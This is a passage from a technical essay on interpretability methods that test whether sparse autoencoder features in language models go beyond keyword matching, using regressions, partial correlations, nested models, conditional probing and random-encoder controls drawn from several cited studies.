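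Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that researchers had early on hoped SAEs would give a crisp and nearly complete breakdown of activations into interpretable concepts, which was more ambitious than finding some interesting features. He saw harmful intent as a concrete test of those hopes, and thought such a breakdown should have done better on it.

The reply is strongest when there is independent reason to think that the model treats the concept as one unit. A model trained to refuse harmful requests plausibly needs something close to "this request is harmful", so the absence of a good latent for it counts against the SAE. The reply is weaker for labels that people created for their own purposes, such as the categories of a customer-service dataset, because a low score may mean only that the model divides the subject differently. Marks's point also applies to high scores, since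 a latent for news agency style can score very highly on a dataset of fake news.

AxBench also tests steering, and its results provide some evidence that a feature can detect a concept well without representing it. Steering adds a feature's direction to a model's activations while the model writes, and another language model rates from 0 to 2 whether the output expresses the concept and remains a sensible answer. Selecting SAE latents with labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. On the leaderboard that Stanford NLP maintains, the label-selected latents average 0.157 for steering across the four settings, compared with 0.165 for the matched latents. Linear probes were about as good as difference-in-means at detection on layer 20 of the smaller model, but they have the lowest steering average on the list, at 0.098.

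Poor steering doesn't prove that a latent fails to represent the concept, because the strength and place of the intervention also matter. The choice of latent matters a great deal too. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to an input pattern from latents that have a recognisable effect on the output. Keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output raised the average in the two 9B settings from about 0.17 to 0.51. Selecting the latent with the highest AUROC takes into account only how latents respond to the input, which a keyword can imitate.

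## Experiments that match single features to words

A feature and a keyword list can classify documents equally well but respond to different documents. If each classifies 75% of the documents correctly and they never misclassify the same document, they disagree on half of them. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that the feature tracks the words in the list. A more direct test is to measure how well the words in each document predict the feature's activation, without using the label.

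### From one term to many

The simplest version of this test computes the correlation between a feature's pooled activation and the count of each n-gram across all documents, then picks the n-gram with the highest correlation. If a feature labelled "building fires" correlated at 0.95 with the count of "fire", the label would probably overstate what the feature represents.

When a feature is compared with many n-grams, the highest correlation is partly due to chance. On 2,250 documents, the highest correlation between a feature and 104,830 unrelated n-grams would be about 0.10 if the counts were roughly normal. Rarely active features are a much bigger problem. If a feature is active in only one document, its correlation with any n-gram that occurs only in that document is exactly 1. Recomputing the correlation on new documents exposes both kinds of false match.

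A feature can track a list of words even if its highest correlation with any single word is low. Suppose a feature's summed activation goes up by one each time any of ten fire-related words occurs, and the ten word counts are independent and have equal variance. The feature is just a keyword count, but its correlation with each word's count is only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32.

The second step is therefore to predict the activation from many terms at once with a linear regression. It uses the same kind of weighted sum as a word classifier, but without the sigmoid, because the target is now a number instead of a yes or no:

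â = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here xⱼ is the count of term j and â is the predicted activation. With more terms than documents, the regression needs a penalty on large weights. Its score on held-out documents is

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where a is the actual activation and ā its average. An R² of 1 means that the terms predict the activation perfectly, and 0 means that they do no better than always guessing the average. A badly overfitted regression can have a negative R² on new documents. For the ten-word feature, a single word gives an R² of 0.10 and all ten give 1.

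The pooling method affects this result. Suppose the feature instead equals 1 if a document contains any of the ten words and 0 otherwise, as it might with maximum pooling, and each word occurs independently in 5% of documents. The best linear regression on the ten words has an R² of only 0.79. The feature still depends only on these words, but a weighted sum can't fully represent the rule "any of these words", which accounts for the missing 0.21. Before attributing such a gap to context, a researcher should try a more flexible function of the same counts, such as a set of decision trees.

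A high R² can show that words are enough to predict the feature on this collection, but not that the feature responds to those words, because documents about fires usually contain fire vocabulary.

In the third step, the researcher trains a classifier on the best-matching terms and checks whether it predicts the label as well as the feature does. If it does, the terms could replace the feature for that task, though they may not reproduce its activation.

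### Human and machine-written abstracts

*Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text*, the early, informal study of paper abstracts, took the first and third steps but did not run the regression. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the AI abstracts from papers' titles and keywords, so they covered similar subjects to the human ones. The latents came from an SAE on the activations entering layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, and were averaged over each text's first 49 tokens.

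The study first compared logistic regressions on full sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 24,576 | 0.944 |
| GPT-2's raw activations | 768 | 0.924 |
| N-gram counts | 104,830 | 0.909 |
| TF-IDF | 5,570 | 0.902 |
| Readability and grammar measures | 12 | 0.654 |

The SAE's lead over n-gram counts is about 70 of the 2,000 held-out texts, but this comparison doesn't measure any single latent. To find the most useful latents, the study used several statistical tests to shortlist about 330, then repeatedly trained a classifier and dropped the latent with the smallest weight. A classifier with only four latents still performed well.

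These top latents might have been proxies for phrases that GPT-3.5-Turbo overuses, as people have observed ChatGPT doing with "delve". The study therefore correlated every latent with every n-gram, about 2.6 billion pairs. It counted n-grams in several ways because a plain word count would not have shown how often sentences start with "The", a common sign of machine writing in this dataset.

On average, the top latents had higher maximum correlations with n-grams than the SAE's other latents. The notes on the best four show how much individual latents vary.

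| Latent | Where it is often active | Correlation with n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| 3657 | The first noun after "this" or "the", as in "This paper" | 0.66 with "this", 0.65 with "this paper" |
| 20629 | "Of", "in" and "for" in phrases such as "led to the emergence of" | No close match |
| 23099 | Sometimes commas and items in lists | None given |
| 22154 | Grammatical mistakes and unlikely word sequences | −0.18 with "this paper" |

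A linear fit to the count of "this" explains 44% of the variance in latent 3657 (r = 0.66). A regression on several terms might have explained much of the rest. The descriptions of the latents are also tentative. Some weeks earlier, the study's author had interpreted latent 22154 as a feature for attacks and security, and the automatic description on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, mentioned data analysis and technology.

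### Eight n-grams for one latent

The study's summary and its detailed results support different conclusions. According to the summary, n-gram frequencies classify worse than the latents they correlate with, so the latents probably represent something more complicated than n-grams. But in the detailed results, for many of the top 16 latents, eight highly correlated n-grams are enough to match the latent's performance. For a couple of latents, two n-grams reach around 70% accuracy.

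The two statements are compatible if the summary means one n-gram per latent. The study also found that a classifier with a few n-grams does worse than one with equally few latents, and the summary may instead refer to that result. Neither reading supports the conclusion that the latents are more than n-grams. A latent that added up eight phrases would perform better than each phrase alone and as well as all eight together, which is roughly what the study found.

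The tie with eight n-grams is not strong evidence for a word list either. For each latent, the study took the 1,024 n-grams most correlated with it and kept the eight that best separated human from machine-written texts. A set of 1,024 probably contains some good detectors of GPT-3.5-Turbo's style, whether or not they have much to do with the latent, so the eight may match the latent's accuracy but occur in different texts. One could check this by choosing eight n-grams in the same way from another latent's correlates. If those did equally well, the match would be little evidence about the original latent. The regression would be more informative still, since it fits the terms to the latent's activation instead of the label.

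### What document totals hide

The study calls its correlations imprecise because they compare totals for whole texts, while a latent responds to individual tokens. A latent can therefore correlate weakly with a word even if it activates only on that word. Suppose a latent is active on one in ten occurrences of "of", depending on the context, and on no other token. If the number of occurrences per text follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts, the correlation between that number and the latent's total is √0.1 ≈ 0.32. Latent 20629, which is high on "of" in certain phrases and has no close n-gram, could be such a case.

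Comparing document totals can also pick out the wrong token. Latent 3657 has its highest correlation with "this", but the study describes it as active on the noun that follows. "This" and "paper" often appear together in abstracts, so their counts are hard to tell apart. The study also cut the texts for n-gram counting by number of characters instead of tokens, so the counts and the activations sometimes covered slightly different stretches of text.

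Working token by token avoids these problems. Two useful measures are the share of the feature's activations that fall on the word and the share of the word's occurrences that activate the feature. In the example of "of", 100% of the feature's activations fall on the word, so the feature is tied to it, but only 10% of the word's occurrences activate the feature, so the word alone doesn't determine the activation. A feature that simply detected "of" would have 100% on both measures.

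### Features for a single token

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, look for features that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as capitalised forms. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens with the highest activations and apply three criteria:

- The gap is (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. It must be at least 0.3.
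- Purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent token and its variants fill. It must be at least 0.6.
- The token must begin a word, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

A feature with top activations of 10 and 6.5, and with "fire" or "Fire" in 13 of the 20 places, passes, with a gap of 0.35 and a purity of 0.65. Oddly, a feature that responded equally strongly to every "fire" would fail because its gap would be zero, although it would be an ideal detector of the word.

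In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 features across all 12 layers pass, or 0.12%. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the same count by the number of features in one layer.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Must begin a word | Features | Share of one layer's width | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
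| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Although these percentages are small, the remaining features may still represent nothing beyond words. About 91% of the 364 passing features are in layer 0, where the SAE reads the model's input before tokens exchange information, so every feature can depend only on a token and its position. Yet only about 1.35% of that layer's features pass. The others must respond to several tokens, to word fragments or to positions, or fail on the gap. For instance, a feature for ten synonyms would fail the purity criterion even if a keyword list could reproduce it exactly.

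The automatic description contains the top token for 64% of the features that pass the criteria, compared with 8% of those that fail. For the other 36% of passing features, a reader who relied on the description might not realise that the feature tracks a single word.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether such features affect what the model writes. They used a different detector for this test because the activation criteria find almost nothing in LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models. This detector selects features whose output direction, the vector a feature contributes to the reconstruction, is unusually close to one token's embedding. The researchers then subtracted a feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit, the model's raw score for that token as the next one.

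In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. The effect on the logit was 13 to 30 times larger in late layers than in early layers, where removing features mainly disrupted the layers that followed.

Some of this effect is unsurprising given the selection method, since a direction that resembles a token's embedding may well contribute to that token's logit. However, the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests against other features with similarly close embeddings. The results support a link between each feature and a word in the model's output, but they don't show that the feature is active only when the word appears in the input.

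The effects also differed between SAE families. After a LlamaScope feature was removed, the token's rank in a prediction read directly from the same layer stayed within twice its original value 96–98% of the time, compared with 62–71% for GemmaScope features on Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues take the high LlamaScope figure as a sign that other features can compensate. If so, an SAE may contain several features for a word like "fire", not only the best match.

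### A judge that looks for surface rules

Single-token criteria can't recognise a feature for a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, cover a wider range of surface patterns by asking a language model to judge each feature. They compare five types of SAE, all with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba:

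- BatchTopK reconstructs the activations of one token at a time.
- Temporal does the same but encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features.
- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average activation of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document.
- Joint-Chunk combines the Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk tasks.

The researchers drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE. For each latent, the judge received ten strongly activating texts from different documents, but not the name of the SAE or the activation values. It assigned level 0 if no reusable rule covered at least six texts, level 1 if a surface rule alone explained at least eight, and level 2 if a semantic or functional concept was the best explanation for at least six. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, markup and punctuation. A latent counted as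 high-level if it was assigned level 2 and no single surface rule was sufficient to explain the pattern.

| SAE type | High-level latents |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 17.2% |
| Temporal | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 29.5–34.4% |

The paper gives Cross-Chunk's share only in a chart. With 1,000 latents per SAE, sampling error is about three percentage points or less, so the difference between Mean-Chunk and BatchTopK is far too large to be due to sampling. One plausible explanation is that a single word has little influence on the average of a long chunk, so a latent for that word does less to help an SAE reconstruct averages.

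The 83% of BatchTopK's latents that fail include both word detectors and latents with no clear pattern, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many fall into each group. Some of the latents that pass may also respond only to vocabulary, because the instructions let related words coexist with a semantic concept and disqualify a latent only when a single surface rule is sufficient to explain it. A latent that responded to "smoke", "flames", "blaze" and seven other such words would have no single trigger, and the judge could reasonably label it "fire".

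The judge's input also contains only texts on which the latent is active, so the judge has the same problem as a person who reads a feature's top twenty documents. A regression on word counts would complement the judge well because it can identify a list of ten words that no single rule describes.

### Describing a feature by its TF-IDF terms

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tests whether a few words describe a feature as well as a sentence does. Bouchacourt and Brison train SAEs on embeddings of medical texts and of users' questions. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, so each feature has one value per document without pooling.

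One experiment described each feature by the terms with the largest average TF-IDF weights across the five passages and five questions on which the feature was highest. For one feature, these terms were "bone", "osteomyelitis", "cells", "bone grafts" and "recognised". A language model given the same kind of examples, plus two passages on which the feature was inactive, described it as representing bone tissue, regeneration, remodelling and bone cells.

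Unlike a correlation between a feature and n-grams across a corpus, this method averages over only ten texts. It doesn't penalize a word for also appearing where the feature is inactive, beyond the lower weight that TF-IDF gives to common terms in general. "Recognised" was probably chosen because it happened to appear in some of those ten texts.

Bouchacourt and Brison scored the descriptions by having MedGemma, a small medical language model, estimate from a description alone whether the feature would be active on a new text. They then correlated its estimates with the feature's actual activity. The table shows results for an SAE with 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active on any text. All descriptions came from the CURE collection.

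| Test collection | TF-IDF terms | Model-written description | Example texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.308 |
| MIRIAD | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.216 |
| NFCorpus | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.190 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.183 |
| Medical sciences | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.173 |
| Biology | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.142 |

A few TF-IDF terms predicted activations about as well as a written explanation. The difference was 0.001 on CURE, and written explanations usually did slightly better on the other collections. A fluent explanation is therefore not enough to show that a feature is abstract, since it may add almost nothing to a list of words.

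A language model interpreted the terms, so the result doesn't show that the features are word counts. Given "bone" and "osteomyelitis", MedGemma can recognise a text about the skeleton that contains neither word. A direct test would add up the weights of the listed terms in each new text and correlate that sum with the feature's activation. If this correlation also reached about 0.44, the listed words would do as well without any interpretation. MedGemma is also a weak judge, which may hide differences between the two kinds of description. It gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76% of cases. Five medical experts did much better on a small sample, where their averaged answers had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, although the sample came from the 60 features with the best interpretability scores.

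Two of the study's retrieval examples suggest that features within one SAE differ in how closely they follow words. The "kidney stones" feature has a value of 0.50 on a question about kidney stones and 0.49 on a passage whose quoted text says "urolithiasis" and "stone episodes" instead. The "laboratory" feature is zero on a passage that recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months but never uses the word "laboratory". The zero is inconclusive because the SAE keeps only the 64 strongest features for each text, and "laboratory" may have ranked just below them. Such cases are still worth testing further, for example by inserting the word into the passage.

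### Matches from random dictionaries

Even a close match between a feature and a word may owe little to what the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measure how well SAEs do when parts of them stay random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which determines the direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. They compare a fully trained SAE with three restricted versions:

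- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and the encoder is free to learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder may adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity to the random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random directions, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

In one test, the researchers choose the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, such as positive reviews from negative ones, and train a classifier on that latent alone. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Guessing would score 0.50.

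| SAE | Accuracy, layer 12 | Accuracy, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.722 |

The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for matching features to words, because the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. Its best latents beat guessing by 62% as much as the trained SAE's do at layer 12, and by 73% as much at layer 19. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since with so many latents, some will match a concept by chance. The language model also contributes, because it is fully trained and even a random direction through its activations can carry information about a text.

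SAEs with random parts can also produce latents that are easy to describe. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from its top texts, then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Its predictions averaged 0.90 accuracy for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The inactive texts were chosen at random, so a description that only named a common topic or a few words could score well.

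The paper's claim that the restricted SAEs "match" trained ones is too strong. Across layers and models, the trained SAE had significantly better single-latent accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons. The soft-frozen version also has considerable room to learn. Its encoder trains freely, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting vector can still include a learned component at right angles to that vector, with a weight of 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

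None of these tests matched latents to n-grams, but the same control would work for that matching. A random encoder could easily produce word detectors, particularly in layer 0, where a latent's activation depends almost entirely on the current token. A random direction has a larger dot product with some token embeddings than with others, so a latent whose threshold lies just below the largest product is active on only one token. Cho and colleagues compared their single-token features with other features from the same SAE, not with random ones, so it is unclear how many such features an untrained encoder would have.

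A researcher could run the same matching procedure on a trained SAE and on one with a frozen random encoder, using the same texts, pooling and number of latents. If the top latents in both SAEs correlated at around 0.6 with their best-matching n-grams, the matches in the trained SAE would be no evidence that training had produced word features. The control is just as useful for latents that word counts predict poorly. A random direction mixes word identity, context and position, so a regression on word counts will often leave much of its activation unexplained too. A low R² for a trained latent would suggest that it had learned to use context only if random latents that are active equally often had a clearly higher R².

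## Tests of whether a feature adds to the words

Even if word counts leave half of a feature's activation unexplained, that half may have nothing to do with the concept. For example, a feature for building fires might activate more strongly in long sentences. A researcher can test whether the unexplained part is useful by checking whether the words and the feature together predict the document labels better than the words alone.

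### Partial correlation

Let y be the label, s the word classifier's held-out score and f the feature's pooled activation. The researcher fits one straight line that predicts f from s and another that predicts y from s, then correlates the two sets of errors. The result is the partial correlation of feature and label given the word score, and three ordinary correlations are enough to compute it:

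r(f, y given s) = (r_fy − r_fs × r_sy) / √((1 − r_fs²)(1 − r_sy²))

In the earlier example of a thousand documents and twenty keywords, the correlation with the label was 0.61 for the feature and 0.70 for the word classifier's score. Whether the feature adds anything to the words also depends on how closely it correlates with that score.

| Correlation of feature and word score | Partial correlation | Share of the remaining label variance explained |
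|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 1.4% |
| 0.87 | 0.00 | 0% |

The last column is the squared partial correlation. At 0.87, the feature correlates with the label only as much as one would expect from its agreement with the words.

The scale of the score s can produce a false positive in the partial correlation. Suppose the feature only detects whether any of the twenty keywords is present, and s is the word classifier's log-odds. The log-odds correlate at 0.67 with the label and 0.77 with the feature, and the partial correlation is 0.38, even though the feature depends only on words already in the classifier. This happens because the probability of a fire levels off near 1 as keywords accumulate, so it isn't linear in the log-odds, and the yes/no feature captures some of what the linear fit misses. If s is the classifier's probability instead, and the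 probabilities are correct, the partial correlation is exactly zero, because the difference between a label and its correct probability given the words is uncorrelated with every function of those words.

### Nested models

Logistic regression deals with the bend directly, because it works in log-odds. The researcher fits two models:

words only: ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁s
words and feature: ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁s + b₂f

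Here s is the score in log-odds form, and p is the probability that a document is positive. The models are nested, meaning the larger one becomes the smaller one when b₂ is zero. An extra input cannot raise the loss on the documents used for fitting, so the models must be compared on new documents. The comparison uses log-loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, measured in bits. Guessing on a balanced yes/no label gives a log-loss of 1 bit per document.

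For the thousand documents, suppose that feature and keywords vary independently within each class, and take "any keyword present" as the word score.

| Inputs | Log-loss in bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| The feature | 0.70 | 80.0% |
| The keyword rule | 0.61 | 84.8% |
| Both | 0.45 | 85.0% |

The feature reduces log-loss by a quarter but raises accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy changes only when a document's predicted probability crosses the classification threshold, and most of the improvement comes from better probabilities for documents that stay on the same side. Someone who compared only accuracies would wrongly conclude that the feature adds nothing.

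### The keyword-by-feature table

With a keyword rule and a yes/no feature, the same comparison fits in a table and needs no regression. The table below compares the feature from the running example with a noisy copy of the keyword rule. The copy is active on 75% of documents that contain a keyword and 5% of those that don't, regardless of the label. Its correlation with the label is still 0.49, more than twice that of any single keyword. Each cell shows the share of documents that are actually about a fire.

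| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Copy active | Copy inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword present | 97% of 317 | 62% of 214 | 83% of 398 | 83% of 133 |
| Keyword absent | 51% of 83 | 5% of 386 | 13% of 23 | 13% of 446 |

Once we know whether a document contains a keyword, the copy makes no difference to the share of fires, but the feature makes a large difference in both rows.

The documents that the keyword rule misclassifies are especially informative. They include 61 documents about fires that contain no keyword and 91 documents about other subjects that do. The feature is active on 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. The copy is active on 5% and 75%, so it repeats the keyword rule's mistakes. Researchers can also read these documents, which makes the comparison easier to interpret than a coefficient.

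The groups can be very small. With 61 documents, the standard error on 70% is about six percentage points. If only 50 of the 1,000 documents were about fires, about six of those would lack a keyword, and a researcher might have to write more documents of that kind. For a trained word classifier, the table needs a row for each band of the classifier's held-out score, such as 0.4 to 0.5, instead of rows for keyword present and keyword absent.

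### Why the word score must be held out

If the researcher computed the word classifier's score s on that classifier's own training documents, overfitting would make s nearly equal to the label y, leaving little for even an excellent feature to explain. The nested model would also give s far too much weight for new text.

Biostatisticians met this problem when they tried to compare thousands of gene measurements with a handful of clinical ones. Their solution was pre-validation, which *Pre-validation Revisited* (Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) credits to Tibshirani and Efron (2002). In the version that *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) describes, the researcher uses cross-validation to predict each observation's outcome from a model fitted without that outcome. Applied to text, this gives every document a word-based score that can be compared fairly with the feature.

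Significance tests on such scores need care. For a least-squares classifier with p inputs, no other predictors and no real signal, Shang and colleagues give the large-sample distribution of the score's test statistic as (C − p)/√C, where C follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. When p is large, the statistic's standard deviation is close to √2 instead of 1, so a nominal 5% test would give a false positive about 17% of the time. This problem affects tests of the word score's coefficient, which are used to check whether the words add to the feature. Resampling the test documents and recomputing the gain in log-loss gives a usable margin of error for the feature's own contribution.

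A researcher who adds all the SAE features at once also has to make the features' predictions on held-out documents. Otherwise, overfitting alone will make thousands of features seem to add to the words. *Sequential double cross-validation for assessment of added predictive ability* (2016) offers a procedure that was built for two large sets of biological measurements but would also work for words and SAE features. The procedure combines penalised regressions and repeated cross-validation with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to show how large a gain arises by chance.

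### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a general form of nested comparison for research on language models. It addresses a problem with the usual practice of training one probe on a representation and another on a baseline, then subtracting the scores. A representation might encode parts of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous, such as "fire", which can be a noun or a verb. Such words are fairly rare, so this representation would score below plain word vectors, even though it encodes exactly the information they lack.

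They therefore give the baseline to both probes. With B for the baseline, φ(X) for the representation computed from text X, and Perf for a probe's score on new data, the two measures are

separate: Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)
conditional: Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and the zeros replace the missing representation. If Perf is the negative log-loss, the feature in the running example scores 0.61 − 0.70 = −0.09 bits on the separate measure and 0.61 − 0.45 = +0.16 bits on the conditional one.

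The quantity that conditional probing estimates is called conditional V-information. V is a family of functions, such as all logistic regressions, and the V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y | B) = inf over g in V of E[−log g(B)(Y)]
I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

where g(B)(Y) is the probability that g gives to the correct label Y after seeing B. Ordinary mutual information would not do here, because it ignores how hard the information is to use. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, even though no simple classifier could find the topic in it. If B were the complete text and V contained every possible function, no feature could add anything. A gain in V-information is always relative to a chosen baseline and a chosen family. In theory it can't be negative, because a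 probe can ignore an input, but an estimate from limited data can be.

Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo, an older language model with one layer of context-free word vectors and two layers that use context. They used the context-free layer as the baseline. Their results are in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, separate | Layer 2, separate | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
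| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 2 appears to lose a fifth of layer 1's advantage on parts of speech by the separate measure. About half of that loss is information the word vectors already had. The later layers of RoBERTa, whose twelve layers use context, likewise lost what the word alone reveals about its part of speech and kept what the context adds.

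The sentiment row is closest to the question about documents. For this task, the probe averages the word vectors over the sentence. A linear probe on averaged context-free vectors is a word classifier, by the same algebra as for the averaged token embeddings in the study of ambition and envy. Layer 1 therefore adds 0.17 bits to a word classifier, out of at most 1 bit in a yes/no label. But the probe uses a whole layer of activations, so we can't draw conclusions about any single feature from this result.

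*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) chooses the contents of the baseline according to the scientific question, and the baseline need not be a layer of the model. It also adds a ceiling, which is the most that can be predicted from the full input. The ceiling helps in interpreting small gains. If words leave a loss of 0.10 bits and the best available model of the whole text leaves 0.07, a feature that reduces the loss by 0.02 closes two thirds of the 0.03-bit gap.

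### Why a gain is ambiguous

Two imperfect detectors of the same thing tend to do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes. This is the only reason the feature gained 0.16 bits in the running example. Another list of keywords could have produced the same gain, so the example doesn't show that the feature uses context.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use simulated data on ice cream and swimming pool drownings to show that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave a misleading correlation. Hot days increase both, and over 120 days they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, because the ratings are a noisy measure of temperature. Ice cream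 appeared to predict drownings beyond perceived heat in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

A word classifier's score is a noisy measure of all the information the vocabulary carries about the label. A feature that measures the same information with different noise will therefore seem to add something beyond the words. More documents make this worse if they are used only for the test. For one set of correlations, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that 16% of studies with 3,000 observations would find a false positive if 80% of the variation in each measure was real, and 48% would if only 40% was real. As the sample grows, even a tiny spurious gain becomes statistically significant, so with 50,000 documents the size of the gain matters far more than its p-value.

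Suppose the word baseline counts only eight of the twenty keywords, and the feature is active whenever a document contains any of the other twelve. The feature is then a keyword rule, and its correlation with the label is still 0.61.

| Inputs | Log-loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Eight keywords | 0.77 |
| Eight keywords and the feature | 0.55 |
| Twenty keywords | 0.52 |
| Twenty keywords and the feature | 0.52 |

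Against the short list, the feature gains more than the one in the previous example did. Against the full list it gains nothing, because the twenty counts already determine whether it is active. A stronger baseline has settled the matter. The same approach works for several other explanations:

| What the feature may supply | What to add to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | More terms, more training labels, averaged token embeddings |
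| Word order | Two- and three-word terms |
| Document length | The logarithm of the word count |
| Combinations, such as "fire" without "managers" | Decision trees on the same counts |

Synonyms are the hardest explanation to rule out with word counts alone. If "conflagration" never occurs in the training documents, the classifier has no weight for it, however large its vocabulary can be. Averaged token embeddings help because the vector for "conflagration" is probably close to the one for "fire", so a probe can treat the two alike even if it has seen only one of them. Another useful test is to train the word classifier on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labels. If the feature's gain keeps shrinking as the labels increase, much of it probably came from the baseline having too little training data.

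A good control is a second word classifier, trained on different documents or with different terms, whose held-out score replaces the feature in the nested model. If adding this score improves on the original classifier as much as adding the feature does, the feature's gain is not evidence that it represents anything beyond words. A feature that passes all these tests improves on every word baseline listed, though it could still represent layout or another property that none of them measured.

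### Selecting features for joint tests

Social scientists have started to use SAE features to find what distinguishes groups of texts, testing many features in one regression. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an SAE on embeddings of whole texts. They then fit an L1-penalized regression that predicts the outcome from the features, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 features have non-zero weights. GPT-4o describes each of these features, and the description serves as a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise attract more clicks.

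To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o-mini marks whether each one applies to each held-out text, and a single regression predicts the outcome from the marks for all 20. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant after a correction for multiple tests, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three competing methods. Each hypothesis has to add to the other 19 in the regression, which is a useful check against redundancy, but the regression doesn't include a word classifier. One of the significant hypotheses about Congress is that a speech contains the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which a single four-word term would capture.

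Movva and colleagues also ran a nested test on the speeches that does include words. An earlier study published 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant. Their example is "oil companies", a phrase associated with Democrats. A count can't show whether the speaker is criticizing the companies, but one of the hypotheses is about such criticism.

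This is good evidence that the hypotheses go beyond those phrases, but it isn't a direct test of SAE features against a word classifier. The phrase list comes from another study and contains no single words, and a TF-IDF classifier trained on the 114,000 available speech excerpts might well have scored much higher than 0.61. The added inputs are also GPT-4o-mini's judgments, not the features' activations. On these speeches, this probably matters little, since the top 20 descriptions predicted party just as well as the activations behind them. On the restaurant reviews, the descriptions explained 6 percentage points less of the variance in ratings than the activations did.

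In the education working paper *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) remove the influence of known background variables before selecting features. Without this step, a feature can predict the outcome for an uninteresting reason. For instance, talk of national parks predicts a politician's party partly because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

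Their method sorts the documents into groups by the background variable and subtracts the group's average from every activation and every label:

f̃ᵢ = fᵢ − (average f in i's group), ỹᵢ = yᵢ − (average y in i's group)

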